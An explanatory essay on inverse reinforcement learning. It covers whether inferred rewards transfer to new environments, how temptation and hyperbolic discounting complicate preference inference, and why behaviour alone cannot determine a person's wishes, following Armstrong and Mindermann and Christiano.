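They tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, going round a wall on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The experts were programs trained on the true reward. For comparison, they used a policy trained by GAIL, a method that also relies on a classifier but learns only to copy the expert. Higher scores are better:

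| | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward depends only on the state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward can also depend on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the point did nearly as well as with the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs instead of running sideways as it had learned to in training. It scored less than half as much as with the true reward. When the reward could depend on actions, inferring it worked no better than copying in the maze, because the inferred reward led the point along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

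However, state-only rewards can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. People also care about actions themselves. A visitor who knocks before entering an empty room ends up in the same place as one who doesn't, so a state-only reward can't represent a preference for knocking unless the state records whether somebody knocked.

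The guarantee also depends on the environment. Cao and colleagues found Fu and colleagues' condition imprecise and supplied a stricter version. When every action has only one possible outcome, their version links two states if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and it requires chains of these links to connect all the states. A maze laid out like a chessboard fails this test if the agent has to move at every step, because each move then takes it to a square of the other color. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every black one doesn't change the agent's behavior. But in a new maze that allowed waiting, a system with this reward could stay on a white square and collect the extra 1 at every step. Letting the agent wait in the original maze would have exposed the difference between the two rewards.

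### Watching the same person in several mazes

Watching the same person in different environments can also narrow down the reward, as with the fern and the cactus. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a small reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls can help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, it values y too, and we can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

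They then ask how quickly an experimenter who can freely decide where each action leads could learn the whole reward function. The experimenter first has the agent choose one square from each pair, many pairs at a time, and keeps pairing the chosen squares until only the best is left. The same procedure finds the worst square. Then, on each remaining square, the agent can either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst squares. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows how much that square is worth. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty, so learning the rewards of 100 squares to within 1% of the gap between best and worst takes about 21 experiments.

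Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has such control over a real person's surroundings. In a more realistic test, they could only add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the system's estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5, even under the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

Cao and colleagues proved that observing a Boltzmann-rational agent in two environments, or with two discount rates in the same environment, can be enough to determine its reward up to an added constant. With β at 1 and γ at 0.9, the true and reshaped rewards in the table both predict that the walker turns left 71% of the time, if it chooses well afterwards. The bonuses no longer cancel if the walker is less patient. At γ = 0.5, the true reward predicts a left turn 92% of the time and the reshaped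 one 97%, so enough observations would tell them apart.

These results require the person to want the same things in both environments, and the observer to know how each environment works, how patient the person is and how random their errors are. The environments also have to differ in a relevant way, since rebuilding a distant part of the maze doesn't help the observer work out why the walker turns left. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests watching one person adapt as an environment changes over time, which may be easier to arrange than two separate environments.

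Much of this theory also assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, but real observers must estimate these probabilities from a limited number of recordings. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proved that, with such estimates, the earlier conditions for two experts no longer guarantee that the reward will transfer. If two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the reward.

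### Recent tests in new settings

Moving only the goal is an easier test, and inferred rewards have done fairly well on it. *TW-CRL* (2025) used demonstrations in which the goal was always in the same cell of a maze, then let the goal appear anywhere in the maze. The average score with the inferred reward fell from 253 to 221, while GAIL's fell from 159 to 55. Both methods could train with the new goal positions, but had no demonstrations of reaching them.

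Inferred rewards can even work better than ones engineers write by hand. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) describes a robot simulation in which researchers moved both the obstacles and the goal. The robot avoided the obstacles with inferred weights but hit them with weights the researchers had tuned by hand for the first scene. The researchers suspect that their method's smaller, more balanced weights helped. This was a single scene, but it shows that a hand-written goal can also fail outside the setting it was written for.

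Researchers who study how people travel also reuse inferred rewards to predict routes to new destinations. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of this work, warns that "the promise should be stated carefully". It recommends that researchers report which differences in reward they can determine from their data, and test whether the reward stays the same across environments.

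The most direct comparison with copying is less favorable to inferring goals. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. The worlds in a set shared one reward function but differed in where actions led. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in one or more of ten training worlds and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. Each score is how far the method fell short of the expert in the worst of the new worlds, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. There were two kinds of training set, one in which the worlds all differed from each other to a similar degree and one in which some were much more unusual than the rest.

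| Method | Training worlds used | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitation designed for varied worlds (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward, worlds taken in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, worlds chosen by the system | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With only one training world, the inferred reward did worse than cloning. This doesn't contradict the AIRL results, because Villin and colleagues' rewards could depend on actions as well as states. With evenly varied worlds, using several greatly improved both approaches and helped far more than switching from cloning to inference. With unevenly varied worlds, taking them in turn was barely better than cloning from one, and inference had a clear advantage only when the system chose where to watch the expert.

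The system chose the worlds in which the expert's behaviour would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that were still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes this way did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The system often picked mazes with no way to reach any goal. The expert then wandered evenly over the squares it could reach, which showed that none of them was worth more than the others.

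Villin and colleagues prove that the possible error in a new world has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training worlds could reveal, so more demonstrations in those worlds can't remove it. If no maze in the training set let the walker into the cellar, for example, no number of recordings would show what the cellar was worth.

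A system in that position must choose among rewards that fit equally well. It could average them, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes, but the same paper proves that a weighting made for one environment can be biased in another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends taking the new environment into account while still learning from the old one. That helps when the designers know where the system will be used, but designers of household robots often don't.

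Villin and colleagues also found that when the expert is less rational than the system assumes, their guarantees hold only with an extra error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible.

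## A walker who gives in to temptation

The demonstrators in those mazes either took the best action or made random errors. Errors caused by temptation aren't random, because temptation pulls a person the same way each time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) examines what a system should infer from someone who gives in. In its example, Alice is walking through a small grid of streets to get lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in.

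A system that assumes she is rational, apart from random errors, will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. If she does the same every day, the system will become more confident, since random errors would sometimes have taken her to the cafe. But her route doesn't fit that conclusion well, because the doughnut chain has another shop closer to where she started, and someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone there.

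### Why the doughnut wins at the door

People tend to give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. One version, *hyperbolic discounting*, uses the formula

value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10, lunch at the cafe is worth 15, and the cafe is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. Alice's values then change as she walks:

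| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 / 5 = 2.00 | 15 / 7 = 2.14 |
| 3 | 10 / 4 = 2.50 | 15 / 6 = 2.50 |
| 2 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | 15 / 5 = 3.00 |
| 1 | 10 / 2 = 5.00 | 15 / 4 = 3.75 |
| 0 | 10 / 1 = 10.00 | 15 / 3 = 5.00 |

The walker prefers the cafe until she is three steps from the doughnut shop, when she starts to prefer the doughnut. From far away, the two extra steps to the cafe hardly matter. At the doughnut shop's door, they cut the cafe's value to a third, while the doughnut keeps its full value.

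This can't happen with exponential discounting, the kind used in the maze, where each step of delay multiplies the value by the same number γ. From d steps away, the doughnut is worth 10 × γᵈ and the cafe 15 × γᵈ⁺², so

cafe / doughnut = 1.5 × γ²

at every distance. With γ at 0.9, the cafe is always worth about 1.2 times as much as the doughnut, and the walker goes past the shop. With γ at 0.8, it is always worth 0.96 times as much, and the walker wants the doughnut from the start. No value of γ makes somebody set out for the cafe and then change their mind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

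Real people do seem to reverse their preferences. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would pick the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. Even so, exponential discounting remains the standard assumption in both inverse reinforcement learning and the branch of economics that infers preferences from series of choices, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes.

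### Taking the long way round

Alice is what economists call *naive*. She sets out assuming that she will still prefer the cafe when she reaches the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues' *sophisticated* walker, Beth, has the same preferences but knows that they will change, so she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the shop.

Whether a detour is worthwhile for Beth depends on how early she decides. Ten steps before the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 / 11 = 0.91 and the cafe, by the direct route, is worth 15 / 13 = 1.15. Alice sets out for the cafe by that route and ends up with the doughnut. Beth knows the direct route would lead her to the doughnut, so she values it at only 0.91. If a side street avoids the shop but adds two steps, the cafe is worth 15 / 15 = 1.00 by that route, and she takes it. Four steps before the shop, the same detour would make the cafe worth 15 / 9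 = 1.67, less than the doughnut's 10 / 5 = 2.00, and she would go for the doughnut.

The detour is good evidence that Beth prefers the cafe but expects the doughnut shop to tempt her. If she preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the doughnut shop, and if she trusted herself to resist them, she would have taken the direct route. A system that assumes she is rational has to treat the two extra steps as a mistake, while one that allows for temptation can recognise that she took them to avoid it on her way to the cafe.

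But foresight can also hide a person's wishes. Evans and colleagues note that if there is no side street, Beth may go straight to the nearest doughnut shop because she expects to end up with a doughnut anyway. Her route is then the same as that of someone who prefers doughnuts.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people who foresee their own weakness can give in sooner than people who don't. Suppose somebody has a cheese that is worth 4 if they eat it tonight, 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after, and they value any reward they have to wait for at half its worth. If they still have the cheese tomorrow, they will eat it then, because 6 is more than half of 10. A naive person doesn't foresee this, so tonight they compare 4 with half of 10, decide to wait, and end up eating the cheese tomorrow. A sophisticated person knows that waiting means eating it tomorrow, so they compare 4 with half of 6 and eat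 it tonight. To an observer, the sophisticated person seems to have a stronger preference for younger cheese.

### Inferring the weakness along with the wish

Since the same walk can come from different mixtures of wishes and weaknesses, Evans and colleagues infer them together. They describe a possible walker by five things: how much the walker values each place to eat, which places the walker believes are open, whether the walker discounts at all and is naive or sophisticated, how large k is, and how random the walker's errors are. For each combination, a program simulates the walker's planning, including any mistaken prediction of later choices, and calculates how likely the observed steps would be. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each combination. The calculation starts by treating all values within set limits as equally likely.

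The system infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop. If k is 1 and the doughnut is worth 10, someone who starts four steps from the shop and behaves this way must value the cafe at between 14 and 30.

Beth's route has two possible explanations if it passes a noodle shop that happens to be closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and gone to the cafe only when she found the shop shut. The probability the system assigns to each explanation depends on whether she would have known the shop was closed.

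Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the cafe. These people rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than mistaken beliefs or a simple preference, such as liking one doughnut shop better than the other, and the system ranked these explanations similarly.

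In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same walker, who ate doughnuts on two of them and took the long way round to the cafe on the other. The system calculated a 59% chance that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people said the walker did. A version of the system that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random error.

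That 54% is 27 people against 23, too close to an even split to show that most people would pick the cafe. It does suggest that people don't just count visits, because if they had, nearly everybody would have picked doughnuts. But matching human judges doesn't make the system right. The walker is invented, so there are no real wishes to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

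### Two rewards behind the same walk

Skalse and Abate prove that if a person doesn't discount exponentially, even unlimited observation of their behavior generally isn't enough to infer what they want.

They begin by asking what such a person will do. In their example, buying a gym membership scores −1, exercising scores −16, and the benefit one step later scores 30, with k at 1. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. People with the same wishes can then behave in three different ways. A naive person joins and then goes home, a sophisticated person never joins, and a *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan whatever happens, joins and exercises.

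Suppose a system already knows which type it is watching, the exact value of k, and how random the person's errors are. It still can't work out the rewards. A walker at the door of the doughnut shop shows why:

1. The true rewards are 10 for the doughnut and 15 for the cafe. The cafe is two steps away, so the walker counts a third of its reward and compares 10 with 5.
2. Now take 5 off the doughnut's reward and 15 off the cafe's, which leaves 5 and 0. The walker compares 5 with 0.
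3. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the walker behaves identically, down to the frequency of random errors.
4. A system that plans with exponential discounting and a γ of 0.9 compares 10 with about 12 under the true rewards, and picks the cafe. Under the altered rewards, it compares 5 with 0 and picks the doughnut.

An observer could tell these two apart from the walk up to the door, because nobody would set out for a cafe that was worth nothing to them. But Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps has a pair of reward functions that behavior can't tell apart. Their construction uses the first place that the walker can choose whether to enter. If that place is a street, the second reward function could add 10 for entering it and subtract 20 for leaving it one step later. With k at 1, a reward one step away counts half, so the two changes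 cancel out when the walker decides whether to enter. The walker's earlier choices stay the same because they don't affect whether the walker gets to the street, and later choices stay the same because every way out of the street has the same penalty of 20.

The changes don't cancel for a system that plans with γ = 0.9. Entering the street carries a net penalty of 20 × 0.9 − 10 = 8, so the system may avoid a street the walker doesn't mind. Larger numbers would make it go further out of its way to avoid the street, and reversing the signs would attract it to the street.

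This problem resembles the one in the maze, where the bonuses cancelled only for a walker with the right γ. It would also arise if the walker discounted exponentially at one rate and the system planned with another. The system could avoid it by discounting as the person does. Any reward that fits the behaviour would then lead to the same policy, at least in the setting where the system learned it. But for someone who gives in to temptation, that policy includes going into the doughnut shop.

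Evans and colleagues get an answer from a few walks because they assume that only places to eat bring rewards. This rules out a reward for walking down a particular street before the system sees any data. The assumption is sensible for someone choosing lunch, but watching Alice could not have established it, however long the system watched, since some people do enjoy a particular street.

Economists have the same difficulty. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that whatever discounting a researcher assumes, some set of rewards will fit a person's choices perfectly. Assuming that certain things affect a person's future but not their present enjoyment usually narrows the discounting down to a few possibilities in principle, but in practice researchers can estimate well only how much people discount the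 next period. They estimate poorly how much of that comes from extra weight on the present rather than ordinary impatience.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people restrict their own future choices, as Beth does with her detour. This evidence can mislead too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) report an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people, in which they offered contracts with a fixed attendance target and a penalty for missing it. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, which makes little sense as a defence against laziness. Accepting a contract also had little to do with how inconsistent people were or thought they were. Some people may just say yes to what a researcher offers. Beth's detour is more convincing evidence because nobody offered it to her.

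### Which self to help

Evans and colleagues define a person's preferences as the rewards before discounting. By that definition, Alice prefers the cafe even while eating the doughnut. Their system therefore gives priority to her lunch plan over her choice at the door. A social media feed that ranks posts by clicks gives priority to what people choose in the moment.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also favour the planner in most situations. They ask what a fully informed person would now wish about their own future behaviour. The hyperbolic formula gives this some support. The further away Alice is, the closer the ratio of the two values comes to 15 to 10, the ratio of the rewards themselves. Her selves all agree except those within three steps of the shop. But O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that any comparison between selves is awkward, because a change that helps one may hurt another.

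As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, the philosopher Michael Bratman defends the planner by arguing that a rational person generally sticks to a plan if they would later regret abandoning it. He allows that regret can be misguided. Alice might regret a doughnut only because she holds herself to an absurdly strict diet. She may also have learned something since making the plan, such as how hungry she is.

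Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much. In their example, somebody takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never ruins the memo, but the person has to stop in time, whether or not they planned when to stop. By the same reasoning, Alice hasn't failed by eating a doughnut if she eats at the cafe often enough to get what she wanted from eating there. A system that helps her wouldn't have to overrule either self at every lunch, but it would need to learn how often is enough, which is hard to do from single walks.

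Sometimes a system doesn't have to choose between selves. The naive gym member who pays and then goes home has wasted the fee, and would have been better off not joining from either self's point of view. A system could warn against joining without taking sides. Taking the planner's side more actively can backfire. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering their contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people per visit would have changed their behaviour as much at a lower cost to society.

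### Smokers and other hard cases

Evans and colleagues also mention someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A system could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what they value. Naive hyperbolic discounting explains part of the pattern. Each day the cigarette is immediate and the benefits of quitting are distant, so the smoker smokes one more and sincerely plans to stop tomorrow.

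Addiction differs from the doughnut shop case because past smoking changes how much the next cigarette is worth to the person. The model can include this if its description of the situation includes how much the person has smoked lately, but the system then has to infer a separate reward for each level of dependence. The conflict between the person's earlier and later selves also takes another form here, since what they wanted before they ever smoked may differ from what they want now.

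A smoker can end up in this position without discounting hyperbolically. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, points out that one more bite of food gives pleasure without visibly changing a person's weight, but very many bites do change it. The same is roughly true of cigarettes and health. Someone who judges each cigarette on its own can smoke for decades without their preferences ever reversing.

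Temptation may come from something other than delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that people also give too much weight to rewards that are physically close or hard to ignore. If the smell of doughnuts draws Alice in, a shop she can smell should tempt her more than one with its door shut, even when both could serve her equally soon. A system that attributes all temptation to delay would then misjudge k, and with it how much she values the cafe.

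Habits fit the model worst. Discounting changes how much a reward is worth at a given delay, but tapping the coffee machine never brings a reward, so no value of k makes it attractive. A system that models only temptation and false beliefs could attribute the taps to a belief that they help. If the person knows they don't, the system does no better than one that uses the Boltzmann formula alone.

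## One behaviour that fits opposite wishes

Evans and colleagues could infer a walker's weakness along with her wishes because they started from a short list of possible weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such a list, an observer can infer nothing about a person's wishes from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

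One of their examples is a hand of poker. A player has such a strong hand that her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. Perhaps she wants to win his money and has worked out that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he does. Her call makes sense either way, even though the two wishes are opposites.

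### Planners and decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann define a *planner* as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It stands for everything that lies between wanting and doing, including a person's biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

p(R) = π

A *decomposition* of a policy is any pair of planner and reward function that produces it. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and reward function.

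Suppose a dinner guest declines a second helping. To keep the example small, say that the guest either wants more or wants no more. A planner has to specify what the guest does in each case, so there are four possible planners:

| Planner | If the guest wants more | If the guest wants no more |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Accepts | Declines |
| Contrary | Declines | Accepts |
| Always accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
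| Always declines | Declines | Declines |

"Declines" appears twice in each column, so if the observer considers all four planners equally likely, the refusal is no evidence about what the guest wants. But suppose the observer is 90% sure that the guest is sensible and divides the other 10% equally among the other three planners. The observer should then expect a refusal with 93% probability if the guest wants no more and 7% if the guest wants more. The refusal is now 14 to 1 evidence that the guest wants no more, but only because the observer assumed that the guest was probably sensible.

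The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy, as "always declines" does here. The second half of the theorem, that any planner able to produce the policy does so for some reward function, is true by definition. So behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never have produced it, such as "always accepts".

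In the mazes, the walker was rational, so watching them in other environments could narrow down the reward. Watching the guest at other tables doesn't help, because the policy already covers what the guest would do at every one of them, and the planner that ignores the reward function reproduces all of it.

### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that fit any policy, and call them degenerate. The first combines an indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second. Its anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives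 −1 for whatever the person does.

For the guest, the three look like this:

| Planner | Reward for accepting | Reward for declining | Why the guest declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | The guest wants nothing and declines automatically |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | The guest enjoys declining |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | The guest hates declining and always does what they hate most |

A robot that serves the food would behave differently under each of the three. Under the first it has no reason to do anything, under the second it tries to get the guest to keep declining, and under the third it tries to get the guest to accept. None of them can represent an ordinary lapse, such as taking a second helping and regretting it, because the guest never makes a mistake under the first two and always makes one under the third.

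The *regret* of a system's policy is the most reward it could have earned, by the person's true reward function, minus what it did earn. Suppose the robot has to decide whether to refill the plate, and it earns 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The worst possible regret is then 2. If the robot refills the plate with probability q, its expected regret is 2 × (1 − q) if the guest wants more and 2 × q if not. The best it can do is toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, since any other q makes one of the two higher.

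Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and others to show that this holds generally. For any policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible, and no behaviour can rule out that this reward function is the true one.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a robot would serve the wrong amount. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about models built from a person's records. If two sets of wishes would have left identical records but call for different actions, the model's chances of acting correctly in the two cases add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most a half. More records of the same kind wouldn't change this, but a direct, reliable statement from the person would.

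### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and it is natural to want to reject them for that reason. Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and it rescues many other kinds of inference from impossibility results like this one. To apply it, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then reason as follows:

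1. Any pair that fits produces the behaviour once a program applies the planner to the reward function. That takes only one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. A degenerate pair consists of a program for the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "do this whatever the reward". So it isn't much longer than the shortest program for the behaviour.

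Suppose the shortest program for everything the guest would ever do is a million bits long, and each extra instruction takes 100 bits. Then no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long, so they are within 200 bits of the simplest one.

The true pair could still be slightly simpler, and a slight difference can be decisive. Under the usual conversion from length to probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair 200 bits shorter would be overwhelmingly more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the true pair, meaning one that people would find reasonable, is longer than the degenerate ones.

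Their main argument is that a full account of people's wishes and mistakes has to specify every bias in detail. In an experiment on anchoring by Ariely and others, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The account would have to explain why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and give its strength for each person. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Choosing one way to divide behaviour into wishes and mistakes therefore seems to take information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Nobody has found a simple rule for doing it, despite thousands of years of thought about rationality.

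Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. Wishes and biases are complicated, but so is behaviour. If the brain produces behaviour by combining something like wishes with something like planning, the shortest program for that behaviour may do the same, and the true pair could then be as short as any other. The long search for a rule doesn't settle this, since nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour.

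Their argument about reversed wishes doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of every reward in the true pair leaves the behaviour unchanged if the planner reverses the signs again before it plans. For example, the guest may want to lose weight and like the food, but give in when a host insists. In the reversed description, the guest wants to gain weight and dislikes the food, but plans as if the opposite were true, and also gives in when a host insists. This description is longer only by the instructions that reverse the signs.

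If those instructions take ten bits, the mirror image starts out about a thousand times less likely than the true pair. This gap, which seems large enough to dismiss the mirror image, depends on how one writes the description. Many engineers express a goal as costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, so for them "minimises these numbers" is an ordinary description of a sensible person. The same words describe a perfectly perverse person if the numbers are rewards, and we can't tell from the guest's behaviour which they are.

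The choice of programming language matters more generally. A fixed-length translator lets a program written in one language run in another, so the lengths of descriptions in the two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be enormous. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails there. The result holds for languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, but someone would already have to know the true pair to design the language with the "0".

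Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the program for the behaviour. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude it either, because its reward is always zero, the simplest function possible. Requiring a simple planner still allows the greedy pair. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it still allows mixtures, such as a guest who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

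### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, which favour one pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour. One example is that people usually do things that get them what they want. No observation of behaviour can confirm this, because every observation fits the opposite assumption equally well. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without a further premise. Behaviour corresponds to "is" and the reward function to "ought".

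The comparison isn't perfect, since whether a guest wants more potatoes seems to be an ordinary fact about the guest. It fits better when a system has to act, because the guest may want both to eat and to lose weight, and someone has to decide which wish the system should serve. The post on regret in Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* series goes further, treating these assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants rather than a way to discover it.

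Some of these assumptions are so obvious that people rarely state them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Other assumptions concern conflicts between wishes, such as a rule that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too long to write by hand, and expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system learns and revise them.

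The theorem covers only behaviour, so another possible solution is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for the poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from her opponent's manner and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which program describes a player who wants to win, as long as the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A brain has no such labels, so a researcher would first have to work out which activity represents what.

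### Knowing everything a person would do

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem two years earlier, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable account of roughly what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every difficulty with collecting data and learning from it, but he still considers it wide open.

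The table is already perfectly accurate, so more data can't improve it. But it doesn't show which entries record the person's mistakes, and a system would need to know that to do better than the person. Christiano therefore calls the model of people's errors "the main affair", and he doubts it would be any easier to write than a complete model of behaviour.

He also doubts that the question always has an answer. Evolution shaped people's decisions, so a principled answer to what the brain is optimising for might well be "reproductive success", which isn't the answer we were looking for.

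Inference can still work on narrow tasks. Christiano accepts that a simple model of human error is good enough for driving, where people are roughly rational. He expects it to fail for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread much more widely and a system would be most useful if it could do better than people.

Weaker assumptions about a person also support weaker conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers somebody who is still learning, and assumes only that they do about as well as possible in the long run. An observer can then work out which action the person prefers in each situation but, in general, nothing else about their wishes. The observer might learn that the guest prefers to decline, but not how strongly. If the person also follows the Boltzmann formula, the observer can estimate the actual rewards, more accurately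 for situations the person visits often. But the paper points out that somebody who is still learning can't follow that formula perfectly, because they would already have to know exactly what each action is worth.

### Learning how people plan from goals already known

Sometimes nobody seriously doubts what a person wants. Rawat and Rust give the example of a player who serves to win a game. Researchers can treat the reward as known and infer the player's beliefs from how they play. If a system could learn from such cases how people plan, it could use that knowledge to infer what they want in other cases.

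Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested the idea on simulated walkers in small grids, where some squares were worth visiting and others worth avoiding. Some walkers planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways. Each type also came in a noisy version. The system's planner was a neural network with planning steps built into its structure. The researchers trained it to predict a walker's behaviour from its rewards, using 7,000 examples where the rewards were known. For another 1,000 examples, they kept the planner fixed and adjusted the rewards until it reproduced what the walker did.

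They judged each inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the possible true reward this earned. They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. In one version of this, they first trained the planner to imitate a perfect walker. The averages across all the walkers were:

| Where the planner came from | Share of possible reward |
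|---|---|
| Assumed that walkers plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that walkers are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from a perfect walker | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without known rewards or an initial assumption that people plan well, the system learned almost nothing useful about what the walkers wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect walker's actions, while the system trained on known rewards predicted 62.0%. Anyone who judged the systems only by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring what the walkers wanted.

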